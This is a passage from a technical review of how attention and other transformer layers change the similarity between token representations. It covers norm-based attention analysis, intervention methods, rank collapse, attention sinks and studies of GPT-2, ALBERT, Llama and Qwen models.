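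*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) interprets a cosine of zero as the update adding a new feature, a negative cosine as erasing a feature, and a positive one as strengthening an existing feature, if features have directions at right angles to one another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the updates switch from erasing to strengthening around the middle of the network. Random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have cosines of about 0.016 in either direction, so even a cosine of −0.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

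The absolute value of the cosine hides whether an update points along the residual stream or against it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) used absolute values for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models and found updates nearly at right angles to the stream in every layer. It also combined attention and feed-forward updates, so the cosine doesn't describe attention alone. The paper's ratio of feed-forward to attention update length, ‖v_i‖ / ‖u_i‖, separates the two. It was between 2.4 and 3.2 in the early layers of the Qwen2.5 models, and closer to 1 in the middle layers.

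Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the last token's vector before attention and before the feed-forward layer in Llama 3.1 8B, for 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Attention changed the vector less than the feed-forward layer did, measured by both cosine and distance. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tracked the cosine and length ratio for whole layers in several model families, and Phi-1 was the main exception to the usual trend.

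None of these numbers determines whether two tokens became more alike. Suppose two tokens of length 1 are at right angles, and each receives an update of length 1 in a dimension that neither used. The cosine between the tokens rises from 0 to 0.5 if the updates point the same way and falls to −0.5 if they point in opposite directions, even though each update's angle and length ratio are the same in both cases.

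### Weighing attention by what it moves

Most early studies of attention plotted the weights a_ij. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed norm-based analysis, which instead measures a_ij ‖M x_j‖, the length of the vector that token j contributes.

"Attention Is Not Only a Weight" compared attention weights with the lengths of the vectors they multiply, using BERT-base and 992 Wikipedia sequences. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives very high weights to full stops, commas and the separator token that marks the end of a passage. These weights multiplied short vectors. For the separator token, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the high weights and short vectors largely cancelled out. Common words also contributed shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were no lower. In a translation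 model, the lengths of the weighted vectors were a more accurate guide to which words were translations of each other than the weights alone.

A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, included the token's own vector, which the residual connection carries forward. They split each token's output into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself. The second part includes whatever the token gets by attending to itself. The context-mixing ratio is

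‖part from other tokens‖ / (‖part from other tokens‖ + ‖part from the token itself‖)

The average ratio depends heavily on the method:

| Method | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of attention outputs | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual assumed to be half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

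By this measure, more than four fifths of a token's new vector comes from the token itself, although a plot of attention weights suggests that almost all of it comes from context. Several earlier studies found that replacing the learned weights of many heads with equal weights barely reduced performance. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that context's small share explains this. In the middle and later layers, context's share was larger for masked words, which BERT has to predict from the surrounding words.

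A small ratio can accompany a large change in similarity, because the method measures lengths, not directions. At a ratio of 19 per cent, the part from context is about 0.23 times as long as the token's own part. If all tokens start at right angles to each other and receive the same vector of this relative length, their cosine rises to 0.05 after one layer. If twelve layers each add that same vector, and we ignore rescaling, the cosine reaches 0.89. The method also leaves out the feed-forward layers.

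### Interventions

Recordings show what a head added, so we can subtract its output from the middle state to find what that state would have been without it. They don't show how later layers would have responded, so to find the head's effect there, we have to change the head and run the rest of the model again.

We can remove a head or sublayer by setting its output to zero or, better, to its average over many texts. If two token representations then end up less similar, their similarity depended on that output, either directly or through later layers that responded to it. If nothing changes, the head may still have had an effect, because another head can compensate for its removal.

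To freeze attention, we store the weights a_ij from a normal run, change something in an earlier layer, and run the model again with the stored weights. If the earlier change still affects the token pair, it acted through what the tokens passed on. If the effect disappears, it acted through the queries and keys. We can also replace the weights with equal ones to test whether the head's learned pattern matters.

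We can replace M while keeping the attention weights fixed. Using −M reverses the sign of the two middle terms of the dot product and leaves u_i·u_j unchanged. In the example, the tokens become (3, 0) and (0, 3), and their cosine falls from 0.60 to 0 instead of rising to 0.92. Applying the same random rotation to all the attention outputs preserves their lengths and the angles between them, but makes the middle terms close to zero in a space with many dimensions. Any rise in similarity that remains after the rotation comes from what the tokens received in common.

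When we replace M, we should measure the effect directly after the attention step. The later layers learned to work with the original M, so we can learn little about normal operation from their response to a different one.

Intervening at a single layer doesn't locate an effect precisely. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* reduced the token vectors at one layer to their strongest patterns across the prompt and measured how much this disrupted the structure among answer options in the last layer. The average disruption peaked within one layer of where rank was lowest in only one of 12 settings.

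### A modified attention layer in GPT-2 and vision transformers

Another option is to train a model with a different kind of attention and compare it with an ordinary one. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (Masumura and Taki, 2025) does this with modern Hopfield attention, named after a type of network that recalls stored patterns. It reports that this attention greatly reduces rank collapse, in which tokens become too similar, compared with a baseline that uses ordinary multi-head attention. The paper abbreviates modern Hopfield attention as MHA, which usually stands for multi-head attention.

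They made two changes to each attention layer. Softmax normally takes the scores s_n of layer n, but in their version it takes a running average of the scores from all layers so far:

h_n = α' h_{n−1} + (1 − α') s_n

The attention module also returns α times its input plus (1 − α) times the attention result. This adds a shortcut inside the module, on top of the usual residual connection around it. Setting α and α' to 0 restores ordinary attention. Neither change adds trained parameters. The GPT-2 experiments set both α and α' to 0.5.

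In an ordinary GPT-2 Medium trained from scratch on WikiText-103, the most common cosine similarity between tokens was 1 in every plotted layer. In the modified model that peak disappeared, and perplexity improved from 20.85 to 19.61. Vision transformers showed the same change in similarity.

Carrying attention scores forward from earlier layers should slow the collapse that Dong and colleagues described. Those scores were computed when the tokens still differed, so tokens that have since become similar can still attend differently. Masumura and Taki proved that carrying scores forward makes the upper bound shrink exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially, even without any shortcut.

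The experiments don't separate the two changes, though. In untrained attention-only networks with ordinary attention, the tokens' deviation from one another relative to their overall size was 0.49 for one layer and 0.0008 for three. With the modified version, it was 0.88 for one layer and still 0.40 for twelve. A one-layer network has no earlier scores to carry forward, so the added shortcut probably explains much of the difference.

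The study varied α and α' independently in its smallest vision model, but reported only the model's accuracy on CIFAR100. It was 71.2 per cent without the carried scores, 69.9 per cent without the shortcut and 72.1 per cent with both. Ordinary attention reached 73.1 per cent at that size, so less collapse did not mean higher accuracy there. In every trained comparison, the two models also have different feed-forward weights. The study therefore shows that changing attention and its shortcut together can keep token representations distinct, but not how much of the similarity in a normal GPT-2 comes from attention.

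### Controls

Random updates of the same length as attention's provide a baseline, because they also change the similarity between tokens. If two tokens of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5 and each receives its own random vector of length 0.5 in a high-dimensional space, the cosine falls to about 0.4 and the squared distance rises from 1 to 1.5. A head that adds updates of this length but leaves the cosine at 0.5 has therefore kept the tokens more similar than random updates would.

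Interventions need the same precaution. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* reduced the vectors at one layer and matched the overall size of each random alternative to that of the real change, to within about 0.01 per cent. An untrained copy of the model is another useful baseline. In Pythia-410M, effective rank was nearly flat across depth before training, and the drop in the middle layers developed during training.

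Shuffling a text's tokens shows how much of the similarity depends on which words are present rather than on how they fit together. Fernando and Guitchounts kept the start-of-text token in place when they shuffled, which makes sense because many models have massive activations on the first token. Shuffling also destroys grammar and local phrases, so it can't isolate the effect of meaning.

Two tokens that attend strongly to each other might start with a cosine of 0.8 and end at 0.82, while two that hardly attend to each other start at 0.2 and end at 0.4. The first pair is still closer after the layer, but attention moved the second pair more. When a head's scores favour similar tokens, attention correlates with similarity after the layer even if the head adds nothing to the residual stream. A fair comparison matches each related pair with an unrelated pair that has the same starting cosine.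 The two pairs should also be the same number of positions apart, because neighbouring tokens attend to much the same context.

Simple features of a prompt can account for much of a result, so it helps to test several prompts. Across 19,880 prompt-model combinations, features such as prompt length, option length and average vector length explained 62 per cent of the variation in how far effective rank recovered in late layers, but only 5 per cent of the variation in where the rank was lowest. Rewording a question without changing its meaning sometimes changed the late-layer geometry more than changing its meaning did.

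To control for wording, the study also used pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens. One version changed "Alice is left of Bob" to "Alice is right of Bob", and another replaced the names with Clara and David. Reversing the relation changed the late layers more than replacing the names did, but the study had only 30 such pairs for one model and 20 for the other.

### When later layers undo the change

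A head can bring two tokens together only for a later layer to reverse it. In a four-layer language model called gelu-4l, six heads in layer 2 remove most of what one head in layer 0 writes. To track this, we can project the stream x onto the vector w that the head wrote:

(x·w) / ‖w‖²

The result is about 1 while the head's output is intact and 0 once it is gone, provided nothing else in the stream points along w. In gelu-4l, it stayed near 1 through layer 1 and fell to near 0 after layer 2's attention step. Across 300 texts, the six layer-2 heads together cancelled a median of about 90 per cent of the first head's output. Most of the cancelling stopped when researchers removed that output from only the values of the layer-2 heads, so these heads were responding to it.

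In some models, this correction starts in the next layer. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares what each pair of layers adds to the residual stream in four models. In two of them, adjacent layers tended to add opposing vectors throughout the first two thirds of the network. The other two did not show this pattern.

If layer 10 raises the cosine similarity of a pair of tokens by 0.2 and layer 11 lowers it by 0.15, a measurement at layer 10 alone overstates the lasting effect. Removing layer 10 and checking only the final layer would understate what layer 10 did, because layer 11 would then lower the similarity by less. We need to measure both the change at the layer itself and how much of it remains several layers later.

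### When removal breaks the model

Removing an output can also produce vectors that the later layers never received in training. For example, LLaMA2-7B's accuracy dropped after researchers zeroed its massive activations. A change in similarity after zeroing a head may be damage of this kind, so it is better to replace the head's output with an average output than with zero.

The model may also compensate for the removal of a head. Fernando and Guitchounts replaced the stream of Llama 3.1 8B at several depths with points from a plane that captured its two main directions of variation. The stream tended to return to its normal path after changes in the middle layers, but often ended far from it after changes at the first layer or near the last. They tested only one sentence, and their replacements changed the stream much more than removing one head would. If the stream also recovers from smaller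 changes, a head could have a real effect in its own layer that is hard to detect at the last layer.

### A procedure to run

1. Choose a definition of "related" and collect pairs that fit it from a few hundred texts. Leave out the first token and any other token with massive activations.
2. For each pair, find an unrelated pair in the same layer with the same starting cosine and the same number of positions between its tokens.
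3. Record x_i, u_i and v_i in every layer. For each pair, compute the change in cosine and in squared distance over the attention step and over the feed-forward step. Split the squared distance into its cross term and squared length, and the dot product into its four terms.
4. Subtract the average change of the matched pairs from that of the related pairs.
5. Repeat the calculation with random vectors of the same length in place of each u_i, and again on shuffled texts with the first token in place.
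6. For the heads with the largest shares, change M to −M and measure directly after the attention step.
7. Replace the same heads' outputs with their averages, run the rest of the model, and check how much of the difference remains one, five and ten layers later.
8. Reword the prompts and repeat, then report the spread across texts and wordings along with the average.

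## What trained models show from the first layer to the last

Few studies of trained models isolate attention as strictly as that procedure would. Most record token vectors after each layer, so their results describe the combined effect of attention, normalisation and feed-forward layers. Some compare tokens within one text, while others compare vectors from many separate texts, which can become alike just because the model treats the texts similarly.

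### ALBERT, the model closest to the theory

ALBERT, a variant of BERT, applies the same layer repeatedly, much as the particle models do, so the layer number can stand for time. Researchers can also keep applying the layer beyond the model's trained depth.

Geshkovski and colleagues passed one paragraph from a random Wikipedia entry through ALBERT XLarge v2, which applies the same layer 24 times, and plotted histograms of the cosine similarities between all pairs of tokens at several depths. The share of pairs with similarity near 1 grew up to the last layer, and grew further when they applied the layer 48 times. Rigollet reproduces the histograms for layers 0, 5, 30 and 48 as evidence that real token vectors cluster, but ALBERT was trained with only 24 layers, so layers 30 and 48 are beyond its trained depth. ALBERT also has feed-forward layers, which the theory leaves out, so the histograms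 don't show that attention alone produced the clusters.

Most token pairs never reach a cosine near 1. In *Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?* (LessWrong, June 2026), the share of pairs with a cosine above 0.9 in the same ALBERT model stayed below about 30 per cent even after 48 repetitions. A single cluster containing 55 per cent of the tokens could produce that share (0.55² ≈ 0.30) if the other tokens were scattered. On long texts, the effective rank stayed above about 55.

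The smaller ALBERT-base did collapse. On a Wikipedia article, its effective rank fell to about 1.4, and nearly all token pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But ALBERT-base was trained with 12 layers, and a second LessWrong post, from July 2026, found that its effective rank fell only after about layer 12. The collapse therefore happened when the model was run for far more layers than it was trained with.

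One theorem by Geshkovski and colleagues gives no rate of convergence, so the slower collapse of the larger ALBERT, in 2,048 dimensions, doesn't contradict it. The June post counts that collapse as evidence against the theory because it takes the theorem to predict faster collapse in more dimensions.

### Which direction the tokens converge to

If all tokens of a text align, something has to determine the direction they share. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (Li and Altafini, 2026) compares a transformer layer with the power method, a standard way of finding the main eigenvector of a matrix. The method multiplies a vector by the matrix, rescales it to length 1, and repeats.

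Once all the tokens have the same vector x, a Post-LN layer without its feed-forward part computes x + Fx and rescales the result, where F is the sum of the value-output maps of all heads. As in the stacks that Dovonon and colleagues analysed, the addition multiplies the part of x along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ by 1 + λ. After many identical layers, the part along the eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue dominates, unless a negative eigenvalue is large enough in magnitude to outweigh it.

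*Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) tests this in the 24-layer ALBERT-large with the feed-forward part removed. The largest eigenvalue of F is 2.07. In 1,000 runs with ten tokens each, the distances between tokens quickly fell towards zero. The tokens also turned towards the predicted direction or its exact opposite, but had not fully reached it by the last layer.

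If another eigenvalue is close to the largest one, tokens can align with each other well before their shared direction settles on the main direction. If the next eigenvalue were 1.9, each layer would amplify the main direction only 3.07/2.9, or about 1.06, times as much as the next one, and after 24 layers the advantage would be less than fourfold. In some other versions of ALBERT, the main eigenvalue is complex, and the tokens' shared direction keeps rotating in a plane.

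Li and Altafini also examined GPT-2, GPT-Neo (an open model of similar design) and BERT, again without feed-forward layers and with every vector rescaled to length 1. These models have a different F in each layer. In nearly all layers, the tokens on average turned somewhat toward that layer's main direction. The alignment stayed weak because the largest eigenvalue was barely larger than the second largest, and because the next layer had a different main direction. In their calculations, adding one very large eigenvalue to the last layer's F turned the tokens strongly toward whichever direction the experimenter chose, which supports their explanation that small gaps between eigenvalues keep the alignment weak in the unmodified models.

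### Two forum studies of GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT

The June post tested the particle theory on seven trained models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT-base and two sizes of ALBERT. The July post used nearly the same models and added versions with random weights. The prompts ranged from about 23 to 512 tokens and included a Wikipedia article on Charlotte Brontë, part of the *Iliad*, a passage of Camus in French, Python code and mathematical notation. Both posts rescaled every token vector to length 1, as the theory does, and compared the tokens within each text.

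In the June study, all seven models developed groups of tokens with high cosine similarity on every real prompt. The post tracked each cluster from layer to layer by checking which tokens it kept. For ALBERT-base, run for 48 layers on a Wikipedia text, it counted about 287 clusters and 57 mergers. Clusters lasted about 5 layers on average, and the longest lasted about 27. The mergers fit the theory, in which clusters join one another, but the average lifetime is short for clusters that should be metastable. Since a cluster could consist of two tokens, many of the 287 may have been brief pairings.

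The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. In GPT-2 small, 87 to 97 per cent of pairs on long texts had a cosine above 0.9. This may not indicate near-total collapse, because even random words have a mean cosine of nearly 1 in GPT-2's last layer, and the posts did not correct for such a shared direction.

A shared direction would also explain why the July post found an effective rank of roughly 250 in trained GPT-2 models. With 450 tokens built like the shared-offset tokens in the earlier table, but with an offset of 3.1, every pair passes the 0.9 threshold and the effective rank is still about 300.

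The June post gives much lower minimum ranks, about 1.6 for GPT-2 small and 5.5 for GPT-2 Large. It calculates rank both before and after rescaling the vectors to length 1. A very long first-token vector can lower the rank only before rescaling, which may account for much of the difference from the July figures.

### The energy falls in trained models

If tokens only attract one another, the interaction energy E from the particle theory has to rise at every step. The June post reports E after each layer for four values of β between 0.1 and 5. For every model, prompt and β, E fell at one or more layers, although it ended higher than it started. A fall means that some pairs of tokens turned away from each other by more than the other pairs turned toward each other.

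This contradicts a strict prediction of the idealised model, but trained models don't meet that prediction's conditions. The June post suggests that negative eigenvalues in the value matrix may push the tokens apart. But its measurements cover whole layers, including the feed-forward part, which can also separate tokens.

A single fall anywhere in 12 to 48 layers is also an easy criterion to meet. The size of the falls matters more, but the June post describes its figures for size as provisional. Its original test could count rounding errors as falls at large β. The new rule counts a fall only if the energy drops by more than 0.1 per cent of its value, but the analysis still had to be repeated under that rule.

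The July post also found drops in energy in every trained model. In trained GPT-2 Large, the energy fell through much of the network and recovered only near the end. With random weights, the energy rose steadily, as it would if the tokens only attracted one another.

### Does training create the clusters or prevent the collapse?

The two posts draw opposite conclusions from their controls. According to the June post, token representations don't cluster in an untrained ALBERT-base, so the clusters must come from training. The July post reports that representations collapse almost immediately in models with random weights, and it concludes that training counteracts a collapse that the architecture tends to produce.

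In the July experiments, most token pairs in a random GPT-2 Large had cosines above 0.9 by layer 5, while the trained version kept a much wider spread. The random GPT-2 did not collapse completely, but the random ALBERT-base came close, with an effective rank below 2. Trained models typically had around 50 clusters per text, and about half of the tokens belonged to a cluster. The random models had fewer, tighter clusters.

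Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as clustering. A text whose tokens have all collapsed onto one point has no separate clusters, so an untrained model can collapse and still fail a test for clustering. But the July post reports about 35 clusters in the random ALBERT-base before it collapsed, so this doesn't explain all of the disagreement. The controls may also have differed, since the July post scaled its random weights to match the size of the trained weights, while the June post describes an ordinary random initialisation. Larger weights make each attention update larger relative to the vector it is added to, which can speed up collapse.

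The July account fits better with earlier findings by Fedorov and colleagues and by Noci and colleagues on collapse under random weights. The two posts have too little evidence to settle how much training changes this in general. They cover about nine real prompts, the models date from 2018 to 2020, and the July post labels several of its explanatory passages as machine-generated. Rescaling GPT-2's token vectors to length 1 also hides how far each update could turn them, because that depends on their original length.

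### Attention sinks and compressed middle layers

In the July study, tokens outside any cluster received almost 90 per cent of the attention in the trained GPT-2 Large from about layer 7 onward, although they were only about half of the tokens. The post suggests that one special token may receive most of that attention. Such a token would be an attention sink, and sinks also help explain a larger pattern in the middle layers of many language models.

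Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, followed six models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and two sizes of Pythia, through 7,500 school mathematics problems. After each layer they recorded three things:

- the length of the first token's vector;
- the share of heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention, averaged over all tokens;
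- the entropy of the squared singular values, which is low when a few directions account for most of the variation among the tokens of one text.

Three changes happened together, usually within the first six layers: the first token became 1,000 to 10,000 times as long, most heads began to attend to it, and the entropy dropped sharply. Changes in the first token's length from one layer to the next had a mean correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. Earlier research called the drop in entropy a "compression valley" and attributed it to the model discarding irrelevant information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give a more mechanical explanation.

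Let x_0 be the first token's vector. The largest singular value σ_1 measures how far the tokens extend along their strongest direction, so it has to be at least as large as their extent along x_0. The squared lengths of the tokens' projections onto x_0 therefore give a lower bound:

σ_1² ≥ ‖x_0‖² + Σ_{i≠0} ‖x_i‖² cos²θ_i

where θ_i is the angle between token i and the first token. In the earlier example of one token of length 300 and 99 of length 1, the first direction accounts for at least 90,000 of the total 90,099, or 99.9 per cent. This holds even if the other 99 tokens are all at right angles to one another. In the models, the sum over the other tokens was small compared with ‖x_0‖² throughout the compressed layers. Most of the compression therefore comes from one long vector and does not show that the tokens of the text had become similar.

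An experiment on Llama 3 8B supports this explanation. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token and left the rest of the model running. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100 per cent to zero, and the first token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the others. In this model, then, a feed-forward layer triggered both the compression and the sinks. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the first token grows in several stages, and the researchers had to remove every stage to eliminate the compression.

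Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the network into three stages. In the first, which covers roughly the first 20 per cent of layers but can be as short as one layer, heads spread their attention widely and mix tokens. In the second, from about 20 to 85 per cent, most heads attend to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so they add little to the other tokens. If a head gives 90 per cent of its attention to such a token, its update is about a tenth as long as it would be if all its attention went to the same other tokens. Such a head can't move tokens much closer together or further apart. The researchers believe that tokens like this, called attention sinks, help prevent the excessive mixing that would make all tokens alike.

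In the last 15 per cent of layers, the other tokens grow longer until the first token is less than 10 times as long, and the entropy rises again. More heads attend to the current token or the one before it. A rise in effective rank at this stage can therefore come from the lengths becoming more equal, even if the angles between ordinary tokens don't change.

The pattern appears early in training, at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in the Pythia models. Something similar happens in Evo, a model trained on genomes instead of text. According to *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026), Evo's longest token vectors grow suddenly at layer 11, where the singular values also become concentrated in fewer directions.

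### Three phases in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2

Lombardo and colleagues pooled vectors from many texts to find where a model stores information about its next prediction. For each layer, they trained a linear map that converts that layer's token vectors into the model's final prediction. They took the directions that each map corrects most and measured how much these directions overlapped between neighbouring layers. They did this for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 226 million tokens to train the maps and 16 million for the later measurements.

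The overlap rose through the early layers, stayed nearly level and then fell. The two bends in this curve divide each network into three phases, which on average took up 19.8, 59.0 and 21.2 per cent of the depth. Changing the number of directions kept moved the boundaries only slightly.

The updates stayed nearly at right angles to the residual stream from beginning to end, so the effective rank separates the phases better:

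| Phase | Effective rank of the token vectors | Updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 20% | Rises to a peak | Add new directions |
| Middle 59% | Roughly stable | Have their highest rank |
| Last 21% | Not the main change | Have lower rank in seven of eight models, and are up to 10 times as long |

In the last phase, the updates become concentrated in fewer directions. Long updates could make token vectors more alike if they all pointed the same way, but tokens with different predictions need updates that lead to different words. Lombardo and colleagues did not measure the angles between pairs of tokens, so their phases don't show whether the token vectors in a text become more or less alike.

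The maps recovered the model's eventual top prediction for about 30 per cent of tokens after the first layer and for about 56 per cent in the middle phase. So part of the prediction exists long before the last layers put it into a form the model can turn directly into word probabilities. In larger models, most of the additional layers belonged to the middle phase, about nine in every ten for Qwen2.5.

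These results are correlations. The boundaries also depend on the trained maps, and a map may have to strongly correct a direction that the model itself doesn't use for prediction.

### When the angles start to reflect the prediction

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, intervened on token vectors to find where a model shifts from processing the context to forming its answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B questions about which month comes a given number of months after another. At each layer they shifted the vector for the starting month toward the average vector for a different month, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Separately, they shifted the last token's vector toward the average for prompts with a different answer.

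Changing the starting month worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the last token worked mainly in the last third. Questions about days of the week and hours of the clock gave the same pattern, with the switch at nearly the same depth for all three tasks.

One study examined the geometry of ordinary text by taking the vector of one token from each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages at every layer. In one set, every token was the full stop at the end of its passage. In another, each was the fourth token from the end, so the tokens were usually different words. For each pair of passages, the study compared the distance between the two vectors with the difference between the model's two next-token predictions.

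For different words, the angle between two vectors was unrelated to the difference in their predictions in the early layers, but in the last third of the layers, vectors at small angles tended to have similar predictions. Straight-line distance did not become a useful guide, and in some layers it was negatively correlated with the difference in predictions. For the full stops, both angle and distance gradually became better guides with depth. When Haim and McNamee shuffled the words of the passages, the link between angle and prediction was no longer consistent, so that link depended on a coherent context and not only on the word at that position.

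In another experiment on the calendar questions, replacing the direction of the last token's vector in late layers, while keeping its length, changed the answer. Changing only the length had almost no effect. The models normalise the vector before the final prediction, which removes most differences in length anyway.

They also tracked the participation ratio, a measure of dimension related to effective rank. If the squared singular values are λ_1, λ_2 and so on,

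participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Two equal values give a participation ratio of 2, and values of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. With each vector rescaled to length 1, the ratio for the full stops rose and then fell in the early layers, and later settled. Different words gave broader curves, often with several peaks. Coherent passages tended to have a higher participation ratio than shuffled ones, so context made the vectors more varied as well as more organised. Untrained models produced differently shaped curves, which suggests the pattern comes from training.

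These curves count the directions in which passages vary and don't measure intrinsic dimension. Coskun and colleagues found the regrouping by answer letter in Qwen3-8B at layer 24 of 36, also about two thirds of the way through the model.

### How a vector approaches its final state

Mudarisov and colleagues also made their comparison with final vectors at every layer, using 1,024 ordinary texts of 256 tokens. The six models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes each of Gemma and Qwen2.5. They call a text's final vector its endpoint. At a given layer, another text's endpoint is a competitor if it is closer to the text's vector than the text's own endpoint is.

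From the first layer onward, a vector was closer to its own endpoint than to the average alternative, but many individual alternatives were closer than that endpoint. By straight-line distance, five of the six models had hundreds of these closer alternatives through much of the network. By cosine, their number generally fell with depth.

An average preference can coexist with hundreds of competitors because most directions in a high-dimensional space are close to right angles. In the simplest version of their model, a vector has a cosine of a with its own endpoint and the other endpoints point in random directions in D dimensions. The share of competitors is then roughly 1 − Φ(a√D), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 1,000 and 1,023 alternatives, the expected numbers are:

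| Cosine with own endpoint | Competitors |
| --- | --- |
| 0.01 | about 385 |
| 0.05 | about 58 |
| 0.10 | fewer than 1 |

A small turn toward the endpoint can therefore remove nearly all competitors, which makes the change look sudden even if the vector turns gradually.

Vectors did not move straight to their endpoints. A vector that did could lose competitors along the way but never gain one. Measured by cosine similarity, however, new competitors kept appearing in layers where the total number was falling. The model therefore revises which endpoints a vector is close to instead of only ruling them out one by one.

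A token's vector can turn toward its endpoint without getting closer to it in straight-line distance. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the angle to the endpoint narrowed while the distance hardly changed. This can happen when the vector also grows longer, which offsets the effect of the turn on distance. For example, if the endpoint has length 1, a vector of length 0.2 with a cosine of 0.1 to the endpoint is at a distance of 1 from it, and so is a vector of length 0.8 with a cosine of 0.4.

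On average, endpoints were closer together when their texts had the same most likely next token, and the cosine distance between endpoints grew as the predictions differed more. Attention may help bring endpoints with similar predictions together by supplying similar information about what comes next. But the last tokens of two separate texts never attend to each other, so they don't attract each other directly as particles do in the particle models.

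### Where the studies agree

Three of the studies divide the network into stages, and their boundaries are fairly close even though they rest on different measurements.

| Study | Vectors compared | End of early stage | Start of late stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Tokens of one text | up to 20% | 85% |
| Lombardo and colleagues | Tokens pooled from many texts | 20% | 79% |
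| Haim and McNamee | One token from each text | none given | about 67% |

The studies agree most about the late layers, where vectors change in ways that prepare the next prediction. The July forum post found a smaller sign of this within single texts. In trained GPT-2 and ALBERT, the pattern of similarities, measured by CKA, stayed nearly the same from each layer to the next but changed by about 5 per cent near the end. Much of that stability is expected because residual connections carry most of each vector forward unchanged.

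Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the token vectors within a single text are highly compressed in the middle layers. Lombardo and colleagues found that the effective rank of pooled vectors rises early and then stays roughly level. Both findings can be true of the same model, though they seem to conflict, because the long first-token vectors of different texts all point in nearly the same direction.

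The earlier example text, with one token of length 300 and 99 tokens of length 1, all at right angles, has an effective rank of 5.5. Suppose many such texts are pooled in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with the long tokens all pointing the same way and the other tokens spread evenly over the space. The pool has an effective rank of about 530, although each text's is still 5.5. A plot of pooled vectors therefore can't show how close the tokens of any one text are to each other.

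## When more similar tokens help a model, and when they harm it

Making token vectors more alike helps a model if the differences it removes are irrelevant to the task, and harms it if the task depends on them. Suppose one entry of a token's vector should be 1 for words about rivers and −1 for words about money, but each token's entry has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Now suppose each token replaces its entry with a weighted average over 16 tokens from each group, and we vary how much of the weight goes to the wrong group.

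| Weight on the wrong group | Gap between groups | Random error | Gap divided by error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No averaging | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0% | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 25% | 1 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 41% | 0.36 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Averaging cancels the errors, so even a head that puts a quarter of its weight on the wrong group makes the groups easier to tell apart. But after one such layer, all tokens in a group have the same value, and further layers can only shrink the gap between the groups. With a quarter of the weight on the wrong group, the gap falls to 0.06 after five layers, and whatever else the layers add can easily hide it. Xinyi Wu and colleagues distinguished these two effects, denoising and mixing, for graph neural networks in 2023, according to *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026).

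### Networks that collapsed during training

Most researchers treat growing similarity as damage. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), repeated attention can only bring representations closer together, because softmax gives every token some weight however long the text is. That is true of averaging alone, which is the case the first collapse theorems cover, but M and the residual connection can reverse the effect.

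Networks that did collapse provide direct evidence of harm. In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) trained Pre-LN language models with 12 or 24 layers and about 10 million parameters. Each attention and feed-forward step multiplied the old vector by a number α before adding its output. They kept α at 1 for the first 1,500 training steps, then lowered it to 0.02 by step 3,000, which almost removed the residual connection.

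The token vectors in the last layer ended up varying along essentially one direction. The networks' loss was 7.55 to 7.63 nats, 1.73 to 1.94 above that of healthy networks. Always predicting the overall token frequencies would give a loss of 7.64. We should expect a loss near this value, because a model whose tokens all have the same final vector makes the same prediction everywhere, and the best single prediction is the token frequencies. Attention was also nearly uniform, at 94 to 99 per cent of the maximum entropy, compared with 65 to 69 per cent in healthy networks.

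None of the 18 networks that had settled into this state recovered in 4,000 more training steps. Hofmann and Mäder then added loss terms that reward varied token vectors, but none repaired the collapse. One term's gradient was about 9 per cent as large as the ordinary training gradient, and making the term ten times stronger didn't help.

The gradient wasn't reaching the query and key weights. With two tokens and M as the identity, a head's output is a x_1 + (1 − a) x_2, so a small change in a changes the output in proportion to x_1 − x_2. If the tokens are identical, changing where the head attends doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient with respect to a is zero. In 17 of the 18 networks, the gradient on the query and key weights was below 0.000001 in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy networks. The added term spread the tokens apart in the early layers, but later layers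 averaged them together again.

### What repaired them

When Hofmann and Mäder gradually restored the residual connection by raising α back to 1, all 18 networks recovered their rank. Setting α to 1 at once increased the gradient on the query and key weights about ten-million-fold before the weights had changed.

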